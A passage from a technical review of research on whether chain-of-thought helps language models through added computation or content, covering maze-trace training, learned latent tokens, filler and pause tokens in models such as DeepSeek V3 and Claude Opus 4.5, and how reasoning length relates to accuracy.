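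Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a chain can help even if it is meaningless. They had assigned the wrong records at random, so a record contained no information about the path the network had to produce, and the network could only learn to treat it as long filler. That fits the added-computation account. Another possible explanation is that a network trained from scratch learns a lot from predicting the records, such as how coordinates work and which cells are neighbours, and would have far less to learn from the path alone. Making the network answer without first writing a record would help to separate the two explanations.

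Mixing correct and wrong records did more harm than using only wrong ones. On a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, models trained with a quarter, a half or three quarters of the records wrong scored between 60% and 65%. With all the records wrong, accuracy rose again to match or exceed that of a model trained with only correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This is probably because the network can learn to rely on records that are always right and ignore records that are always wrong, but cannot distinguish the two kinds when they are mixed.

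The results for Qwen3-8B are less striking but more relevant to ordinary models. Training on records of the wrong maze gave slightly worse results than training without records on two of the three kinds of maze in the table, and much worse results on the third, the caves. On mazes with long corridors, only correct records helped, by 21 points. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others because the model trained on wrong records scored far above the 1.3% it scored before fine-tuning, but so did the model trained only on paths. They add that Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may have included maze problems, so that it needed to learn only the answer format. In these results, a pretrained model benefited from records only when their content was correct.

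They also compared the length of the models' records with the length of a correct search. For a model trained from scratch, the two lengths had an almost perfect rank correlation on mazes of the type used in training. On an unfamiliar type, the relation disappeared. On trivial grids with start and goal in open space, long records were a sign that the problem was unfamiliar rather than hard. The model solved five of 100 such grids and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

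### Learned tokens in place of words

Researchers can also give a model new tokens that mean nothing at first and let training settle what they are for. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 such tokens to existing models. The model writes up to 128 of them before its answer, and it may write nothing else in that part of the reply. Training has three steps, and the researchers run the first two three times over before moving on to the last:

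1. The model trains on a question, an ordinary written chain, a string of new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written chain but the answer cannot, so anything useful in the chain has to pass through the new tokens. In the first round the string is random.
2. The researchers drop the written chain. The model produces its own string from the question alone and trains on that string together with the right answer.
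3. The researchers apply reinforcement learning, with a second language model scoring the replies.

After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 144 tokens per question, including the answer. After comparable training with written chains, it scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 50.5% with 174 tokens after the first kind of training and 51.5% with 1,382 after the second. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.6% on MATH-500 with the new tokens and 95.0% with words. The models got nearly the same accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each token helps simply by adding a forward pass.

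Pause tokens did much worse. Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning with pause tokens, down from 82.4% before any of this training. Goyal and colleagues also got weak results from pause tokens when the model had not been pretrained with them. This is not quite a fair comparison, because the pause model did not go through the same three steps. Ramji and colleagues made a better one by varying the vocabulary size from a single token up to 512. Accuracy generally rose with the number of different tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A choice among 64 tokens can carry up to six bits of information into the next forward pass, so 128 such choices can carry up to 768 bits, while a repeated pause token carries none.

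The order of the tokens mattered too. Shuffling them before the model answered lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly the level before training. Shuffling the steps of the written chains lowered the comparable model's accuracy by 11 points. The model therefore uses the content of the new tokens, though no human reader could follow it. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning tokens in general carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that their English meaning is a poor guide to what they do. On this view, the content account can be correct even where the text misleads a reader.

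*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes another way of making such a vocabulary, which is to group a model's internal states into clusters and give each cluster its own token. The stated reason is that separate tokens are easier to train with than raw internal states.

Ramji and colleagues switched off the built-in thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, so the written chains they compared with the new tokens are far shorter than those of many reasoning models. Some of the saving is also possible without new tokens. An older method, which removes the written steps a few at a time during training, reached 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, though it did less well with a smaller model. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, Qwen3-8B scored 24.4% with the new tokens and 25.6% with written chains. With the new tokens, it still used 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most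 128 were new. The rest was ordinary text in the reply, which probably contained much of the working.

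## Giving meaningless tokens to models not trained to use them

Models trained on dots or pauses can learn to use them. A simpler test of the added-computation account is to put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer in a model with no such training. Any gain must then come from something the model learned in ordinary training. Early experiments found no gain, apart from some odd results with GPT-4. Since 2025, researchers have found gains in some models on some tasks. A few are large, and it is not yet clear whether all the gains have the same cause.

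### The first tests

Lanham and colleagues ran the test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing their model's chain of thought with a row of periods. For each question, they varied the row's length in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written. The periods did not raise accuracy on any set. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

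This is good evidence for one of the eight sets and weak evidence for the rest. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the written chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and the periods recovered none of that gain. On the other seven sets, the written chain changed accuracy by less than five points, and lowered it on one of them, so there was little gain for the periods to reproduce.

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, asked models to write the filler themselves, such as "a b c d e" before the answer to a maths problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit. GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. Its score on the GSM8K word problems rose fairly smoothly as the filler got longer.

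Sachan expected filler to help only where a model can work in parallel. A model could find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by testing many candidates at once, whereas Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, needs one division after another. But word problems mostly have to be solved one step at a time, so GPT-4's gain on GSM8K is puzzling. One commenter on the post suggested an explanation unrelated to computation. Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant can make it worse at maths, and a strange row of letters might push the model out of its assistant habits. Later experiments have given this kind of explanation some support.

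Pfau and colleagues reviewed these results in 2024 and warned that they did not show what larger models would do.

### Gains in larger models

Filler greatly improved the scores of the most capable recent models in tests by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The tests, described in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, use questions that require a model to chain two or three facts together and answer without writing any reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of his results, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-fact chains from 18% to 34%.

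Greenblatt also tried repeating the question several times, which worked about as well as filler. A repeated question has meaning but adds no new information. One reason it might help is that the network cannot start computing a product such as 17 × 24 until it reaches the 24. In a second copy of the question, it can start at the 17 because it has already processed both numbers.

Outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of Gemini or Claude, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Their prompt starts by asking for an immediate answer with no reasoning and mentions that filler will follow the question. Next come five worked examples containing the same filler, then the real question, the filler and the word "Answer:". For the tasks that depend on general knowledge, the researchers kept only facts that the model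 could usually state when asked directly, so most errors should come from combining facts in an immediate answer rather than from not knowing them. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | n/a |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
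| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is small, even though 135 of its 1,500 answers (9%) changed from wrong to right with counting filler. Filler must therefore also have changed a fair number of answers from right to wrong. Kimi K2's figures for the equations come from a slightly easier version of the task.

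In the equations task, the model has to find 51 among several irrelevant definitions, double it, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that and subtract 79 to reach 164. Each step depends on the one before. A gain of 30 points is surprising because dots add parallel computation but no further serial steps. A chain this short probably already fits into DeepSeek V3's 61 layers, and the model is probably limited by how much it can compute in parallel. Without filler, the last few positions have to find the right variable, keep track of the constants and do the arithmetic, whereas filler lets the network spread this work over many positions at each layer. If this is right, dots should stop helping once a problem has more dependent steps than the layers can compute. Brauer and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so their results do not test that prediction.

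Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition. With scrambled numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower, though still above the score without filler. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and fell at very long lengths.

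The effect varies among large models. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on letter positions and nothing on addition. The effect can also occur in a reasoning model. When the researchers suppressed the ordinary reasoning of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to reason before answering, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When asked to write the filler itself, the model did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

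### Looking inside DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues used three tests to find out what happens at the filler positions. The first measures attention, which is how much each position draws on each earlier one, in shares that add up to 100%. Most of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, its share in that layer drops to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% when there are ten dots and 18% when there are 100. The dots attend to the question, so the answer position gets much of what it needs through them.

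For the second test, they translated the internal state at each dot into the number it most resembled, as they had when comparing dots with written steps. On two-fact addition with ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. The model had recalled the two facts but failed to add them, which may be why extra room for recalling facts helped it so little on this task.

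These readings show that the numbers are present at the dots, but the model might not use them. The third test checks this by swapping stored states between problems. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as 93 plus Mozart's age at death and 93 plus the atomic number of tungsten. They ran the model on one question but replaced only the stored states at the dots with those from the other. If the model ignored the dots, the swap would change nothing.

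With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the swap changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but only 6% of the answers became the other question's answer. The swap mostly spoiled the calculation, which suggests that the model combines the information at the dots with information it gets directly from the question.

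A narrower version of the swap experiment used two-fact addition with 50 dots. The first number was readable at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Swapping only those 12 moved the other answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53 and 12 for the remaining 41. The model therefore relies mainly on the positions where the number is readable.

A commenter on Sachan's post had already pointed out a limit of such swaps. A model could copy the details of the problem to the filler positions and solve it there, even if it could have done equally well without them. Swaps can therefore show where the model does the computation, but not whether the extra positions let it do more. Showing that requires accuracy gains, which are large for DeepSeek V3 on two of the four tasks.

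In Brauer and colleagues' comparison of dots with written steps, the processing of dots looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, and they do not claim that the two kinds of processing use different algorithms. They also ran most of the internal tests on compressed copies of the models.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

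Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested a wider range of models and filler. Their 17 kinds of filler include counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"), the word "pause" and random tokens. Each kind used the same sequence for every question. They used three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, working out arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. In the main comparison, the prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens.

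The largest gain in that comparison is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies when the researchers asked for only filler and an answer. They discarded those replies, and the rest were probably answers to easier problems. A test on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much this can inflate accuracy. That model also wrote out its reasoning in 61% of replies, and 67.4% of the rest were correct. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, so that the model couldn't reason in text first, accuracy was about 57%.

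The table leaves out Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 because their providers do not let users write the start of a reply. For the other ten models, it shows accuracy without filler, in per cent, and the change with filler, in percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | +10.7 | 96.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | +11.2 | 71.8 | +10.0 |
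| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | −1.8 | 70.6 | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | +8.7 | 61.0 | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | −2.9 | 99.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | +0.6 | 77.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | +0.2 | 31.5 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | +1.5 | 42.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | −1.3 | 69.6 | −0.4 |

Changes of two or three points are weak evidence of a real effect here. Baherwani and colleagues report margins of about 1.5 points as 95% confidence intervals, but on 1,000 problems that is about one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Testing on the same problems with and without filler makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The three closed models' gains of nine to eleven points on arithmetic are much larger than this uncertainty. None of the seven open-weight models clearly gained on that task.

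The position of the filler mattered for Opus 4.5, as it did for DeepSeek V3. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by 1.6. Removing the mention of filler from the instructions made no difference, so the model was not simply following a hint to think harder.

If filler tokens helped only by adding forward passes, all 17 kinds of filler should work about equally well. For Opus 4.5, almost all kinds improved accuracy and none reduced it, but the size of the gain varied. Random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. The choice of filler had larger effects on Qwen3-235B. On multiplication without worked examples, random numbers and digits of pi lowered its accuracy. With ten examples, the same sequences were among the most helpful, and the kinds that had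 worked best without examples did worst. At one filler length, all 17 kinds raised accuracy when the prompt had two examples, by an average of three points. The average gain from 100 filler tokens was 1.6 points with two examples, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty.

Some filler changed the form of the reply. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples when the researchers ran it on their own computers. Fibonacci numbers raised that score by 1.5 points. Names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote very long replies. Filler that was one-quarter animal names produced replies so long that the server timed out. The model presumably could still multiply. Since filler can lower a score this much by changing the format of the reply, a small gain could also come from a change in format, with no extra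 work on the problem.

The same model scored 99.3% on the same multiplication problems through a commercial service, about nine percentage points higher than on the researchers' machines. That difference is nearly as large as the best gains from filler, so comparing one paper's score without filler to another paper's score with filler would be a mistake.

### When the filler cannot see the question

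Baherwani and colleagues directly tested whether filler helps because the model works on the problem at the filler positions. In Qwen3-235B, they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the filler positions could contain nothing about the numbers to multiply. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

With no worked examples, counting filler raised accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when attention was blocked so that the filler could not read anything earlier. In a related experiment, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The paper does not explain why the starting scores differ so much, but filler helped in both experiments, with or without blocking. Random numbers with ten examples also kept their small benefit when attention was blocked.

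In these cases, extra computation on the question cannot be the cause. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the answer position distributes its attention, or that the distance between the question and the answer may matter. Filler may also prepare the model to give a short numerical answer, much as worked examples do.

Their other tests on Qwen3-235B used the code task, on which animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. In a prompt with Fibonacci filler, they replaced the internal states at the filler positions with the states that animal names would have produced. Replacing them in any one of the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference between the two. Replacing them in layer 70 or later made things slightly worse than leaving the Fibonacci states alone. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the right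 answer from the average of the states at the filler positions. At layer 75, it was right 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler, compared with 20% for guessing. Animal names therefore lead to states that contain more information about the answer, although the classifier doesn't show that the model uses it.

This is consistent with the results of the swaps in DeepSeek V3. Qwen3-235B gained only a few points on multiplication, which some general effect of extra text could easily produce. DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points on one task and 30 on another, and its answers changed when researchers changed what was stored at the dots. Blocking the dots from reading the question in DeepSeek V3 would show how much of those gains comes from work on the problem. If the gains disappeared, that would be clear evidence for the added-computation account.

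### Why the results disagree

Differences between models only partly explain why early studies found no benefit from filler tokens and later ones did. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points from filler on systems of equations in one study but nothing on nested arithmetic in another, although its scores without filler were similar (31% and 23%). The tasks may explain the difference. An equation puzzle involves matching names and discarding distractors, which a network can do in parallel, whereas nested arithmetic is a longer sequence of dependent operations. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 4.5 did gain on nested arithmetic.

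How much filler can help also depends on a model's score without it. Gemini 3 Flash already scored 96% on multiplication, and GPT-5.5 scored over 98% on both tasks, so these problems are now too easy to show whether filler helps the newest models. Qwen3.5-397B could hardly do the arithmetic at all when run on the researchers' machines, and no kind of filler changed that. A model probably needs to be close to solving a problem for filler to make the difference. However, DeepSeek V3.2 started slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic and gained nothing, while Sonnet gained nearly nine points.

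In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added filler of 16 to 8,192 characters, such as spaces, periods and dashes, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The prompts had no worked examples. The largest gain they report, 12.4 points, was for SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on ARC with spaces as filler.

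| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 1,024 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 53.0 | 52.9 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.2 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.8 |

The large models gained almost nothing, as Lanham and colleagues also found on the same two tests with a much larger model. With several thousand spaces, most of the models fell to around 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Greenblatt found that the most capable models gained most from filler, while Jang and colleagues found the opposite. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that scores 95% on ARC has little room to improve, while Greenblatt's chained-fact questions leave plenty.

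Jang and colleagues believe that the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity, but their scoring method allows a simpler explanation. For each multiple-choice question, they took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write an answer. SmolLM2 scored only 42.7% on ARC, and a weak model may favour one letter for reasons unrelated to the question, such as the layout of the options. Filler could raise accuracy by weakening that preference, without improving the model's reasoning. They also tried six kinds of character at many lengths, and the best of so many scores will look better than a typical one. A test that blocked attention from the filler to the question would help here as well.

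In the same study, models did better on maths problems when the filler came just before the word "Answer:" than when it came just after. Jang and colleagues explain that a model that has just read hundreds of spaces tends to predict another space. A researcher who tested filler only after "Answer:" would have concluded that models cannot use it.

All of these gains are smaller than what models get from writing out their reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge this for their own tasks, and on AQuA the model that Lanham and colleagues tested gained 15 points from its written chain of thought and none from periods. Extra processing therefore does not account for the whole benefit of a chain of thought. It can account for part of the benefit on short problems that a model can nearly solve without writing out its reasoning, at least for DeepSeek V3.

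### Trying to train the gain into Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues also asked whether training would strengthen the effect in a model that shows little of it. They used reinforcement learning to train all the parameters of Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. The prompt contained ten examples with various kinds of filler, and the model wrote its own filler before each answer. The reward depended only on whether the product was correct, so training did not directly favor any kind of filler.

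The model still developed strong preferences, and after about 30 rounds of training it was writing mostly NATO words, colours and fruits. After 114 rounds, its accuracy on multiplication without examples had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%. But it had learned to multiply better with or without filler. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% with random numbers that the researchers supplied and 73.30% with random numbers that it wrote itself. These differences are within the noise. NATO words, which it had favoured during training, raised its accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

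The one observed difference was that filler slightly raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts would be right, without making a single attempt much more reliable. The paper speculates that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers, but it offers no direct evidence, and a little more variety between attempts would produce the same result.

They next fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on replies from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler. In these replies, Opus had written a count or a row of dots before its answer. Qwen3-235B learned to reproduce the filler and its accuracy improved, but it did just as well when it answered without filler. This is what one would expect if Opus does the useful computation in its internal states, since the filler text contains nothing about the problem.

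Goyal and colleagues' small model did better when it was trained on pause tokens from the start of pretraining, and 3SUM networks needed training examples with parallel written steps. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 apparently needed no such training. To find when models become able to benefit from filler, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model with 13 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They added 64 line breaks to the ARC questions. The line breaks lowered accuracy for most of pretraining, but raised it slightly late in the second and last stage. Throughout the instruction tuning that followed, accuracy was about one point higher with line breaks than without them.

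## Reasoning length and correctness in ordinary use

In the filler experiments, researchers chose how many extra tokens the model processed. In ordinary use, a reasoning model stops on its own, and there are two common ways to see how its accuracy varies with the length of its reasoning. One is to compare the same model's scores at different effort settings. These usually rise with effort and then flatten. The other is to ask the model the same question many times and compare the long attempts with the short ones. The short attempts are usually more accurate. The two findings generally don't conflict, because the chains are long for different reasons in the two comparisons.

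### Scores at different effort settings

Researchers often cite OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, to support the view that more thinking gives better answers. It includes a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME competition problems, with one attempt per problem, against test-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further point of accuracy takes more compute than the last. OpenAI did not explain how it varied o1's thinking time.

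Some of o1's best results came from parallel scaling, which means running several separate chains and combining their answers, as opposed to sequential scaling, which means making a single chain longer. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one chain per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Voting helped far less on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where 64 chains raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

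The same distinction matters for o3-preview, the model that followed o1. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids (it is unrelated to the ARC science questions). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 76% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, with 6 samples and 88% with 1,024 samples, which used 172 times as much compute. The extra 12 points came from running more chains, so they don't show how the length of a single chain affects accuracy.

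Current models offer effort settings, and those of xAI's Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, are well documented. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) with figures from *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models. The company's Intelligence Index averages a range of tests. The token counts come from the index's tasks, not the ARC puzzles.

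| Effort setting | Intelligence Index | Reasoning tokens per index task | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 2,000 | 74.8 | 27.6 |
| Medium | 43 | 14,000 | 87.5 | 61.3 |
| High | 44 | 19,000 | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Extra high | 44 | 20,000 | 87.0 | 67.1 |

Grok's only published drop here is half a point on ARC-AGI-1 between medium and high effort, which is too small to mean much. The puzzle set behind these scores had 100 tasks when ARC Prize tested o3-preview, so half a point would be half a task. ARC Prize also publishes Grok's results on individual public puzzles, which change in both directions between settings. Grok solved some puzzles at medium effort that it missed at extra high, and at least one at low effort that it missed at all three higher settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score was still rising at the top setting.

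The flattening of the index is also weak evidence that longer reasoning stops helping. The score levelled off at the top largely because Grok hardly reasoned for any longer, although each task cost 25% more. From low to medium effort, Grok wrote seven times as many reasoning tokens and gained eight points, or about three points per doubling. At that rate, going from 14,000 to 19,000 tokens should add about one point, as it did, and going from 19,000 to 20,000 should add almost nothing. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it fits the logarithmic pattern that OpenAI reported for o1.

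Effort settings change more than the length of the reasoning. Grok's output outside its reasoning rose from about 8,000 tokens per task at low effort to about 17,000 at high effort, so it also wrote longer answers or took more actions. Scores from different pages may not be comparable. One Artificial Analysis page gives Grok 4.6 at extra high effort a score of 44, and another gives it 31.

A simpler comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several open models this way on programming problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three problem sets, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 40.6% to 61.6% and that of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B from 77.8% to 83.7%. On the easier sets, two of the larger models did slightly worse with reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 96.3%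 to 95.7% on HumanEval, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) fell from 88.6% to 88.1% on MBPP. These drops amount to one problem out of 164 and two out of 378. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to replies that hit the token limit. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B hit the limit on 19 HumanEval problems but failed only seven, so at least 12 of those replies still passed.

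Comparing settings has an advantage over comparing attempts. The user picks the setting before the model starts, and every setting is tested on the same questions, so neither a hard question nor a bad start can affect the choice of setting. But developers choose which settings to sell, and they have little reason to offer a top setting that scores worse than the one below it, so published scores probably understate how often more reasoning lowers accuracy. An average over a whole test can also hide questions on which extra reasoning made the answers worse.

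### Long and short attempts at the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times. For each question, they compared the attempt with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest and one chosen at random. They used 90 problems from three maths competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of reasoning tokens for the maths problems in brackets. R1-32B is a distilled model, and R1-670B is a later version of DeepSeek-R1 itself.

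| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 (7,083) | 47.7 (12,270) | 28.9 (19,098) | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 (5,791) | 55.5 (11,218) | 37.8 (19,233) | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 (10,109) | 68.9 (14,685) | 56.7 (21,867) | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 (12,750) | 78.2 (18,954) | 58.9 (24,615) | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

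On maths, choosing the shortest chain gave accuracy 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points higher than choosing a random one. Hassid and colleagues report that choosing the longest chain lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks, although their figures for R1-670B on maths show a loss of 19.3. The loss from the longest chain is better supported than the gain from the shortest. QwQ-32B's 2.2-point gain from the shortest chain amounts to two problems out of 90, and R1-670B gained nothing from it on GPQA-Diamond.

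Here, "short" and "long" describe a chain relative to the same model's other attempts at the same question. On maths, R1-670B's shortest chains were longer on average than a typical chain from LN-Super-49B, and far more accurate. These results therefore do not identify a number of tokens at which reasoning starts to reduce accuracy.

Hassid and colleagues left out reasoning chains that had not finished within the 32,768-token limit, because these were often stuck in endless loops. Including them would probably have made long chains look even worse.

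Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ran a similar test on two small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They drew ten answers to each question from GSM8K and MATH and ranked them by length. For the model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. For the other model, DeepScaler, it peaked at the shortest answer on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy declined among longer answers. For over 60% of questions, the shortest answer was correct.

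Su and colleagues suggest that if a short answer is correct, any longer one is overthinking, meaning it uses more reasoning than needed. Overthinking is merely verbose if the answer stays right, but harmful if the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. They mean the harmful kind, since they argue that extra text introduces new errors and compounds small ones. They also claim that comparing answers to one question holds every factor except length constant, but two attempts can differ in much more than length.

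If shorter chains are right more often, you can use length to choose between answers without knowing the reason for the correlation. Hassid and colleagues ran several chains at once, stopped the rest as soon as three had finished, and took a vote among the three answers. On R1-670B, this beat an ordinary vote among complete chains by about four points when both methods used an average of 100,000 tokens per problem.

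### Harder questions produce longer chains

The most familiar explanation for why long chains are wrong more often is that models write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often. Hassid and colleagues split their maths problems into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. R1-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. If these chains were pooled, accuracy would fall steeply with length even if length itself had no effect.

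Several widely quoted comparisons pool questions in this way. On MATH, DeepScaler's correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106, while the DeepSeek model's averaged 2,907 and 6,521. The token limit also affects these averages. Su and colleagues capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, and an average above 6,000 for wrong answers suggests that the limit cut off many of them before the model gave a final answer. Those answers count as wrong even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

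In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, attempt each of 30 AIME problems 32 times, producing 960 chains of reasoning. (The paper gives the exam as AIME 2024 in one place and AIME 2025 in another.) They sorted the chains into five groups by length and found that accuracy fell with each increase in length. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the extra computation in long chains is largely unproductive. But each group mixes chains from different problems, and hard problems must be more common among the long chains, so accuracy would fall somewhat with length even if the extra reasoning were productive.

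There is good evidence that models write more on harder problems. Su and colleagues looked at MATH problems that DeepScaler got right in all ten attempts. DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on those that the DeepSeek model also always solved, and 2,833 on those that the DeepSeek model sometimes or always missed. The second group was presumably harder, even though DeepScaler solved both groups every time.

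Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant, so the results of Hassid and colleagues are stronger evidence than the pooled ones. In their maths data, correct chains were shorter on average than incorrect ones at every level of difficulty. For R1-32B, correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens and incorrect ones 13,700 on the easiest third of questions, 10,900 and 17,300 on the middle third, and 14,400 and 15,800 on the hardest. Questions within a third still vary in difficulty, but much less than in the whole set.

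The length gap between correct and incorrect chains narrows on hard questions and disappears on the hardest ones in GPQA-Diamond. On the hardest third of that benchmark, correct chains were slightly longer than incorrect ones for three of the four models (for example, 11,100 against 10,600 tokens for QwQ-32B), and the averages were equal for the fourth, R1-670B. Hassid and colleagues say that correct answers are typically shorter for both easy and hard questions, but their figures do not support this for hard science questions.

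### Runs that get lost

When a model answers the same question 20 times, one attempt may begin with a method that works and another with one that fails, because the program that runs the model picks each token partly at random. An attempt that starts badly tends to run longer, as the model finds contradictions, backs up and tries again, and it is also more likely to end in a wrong answer. In that case the bad start causes both the length and the error, and the length itself may do no harm.

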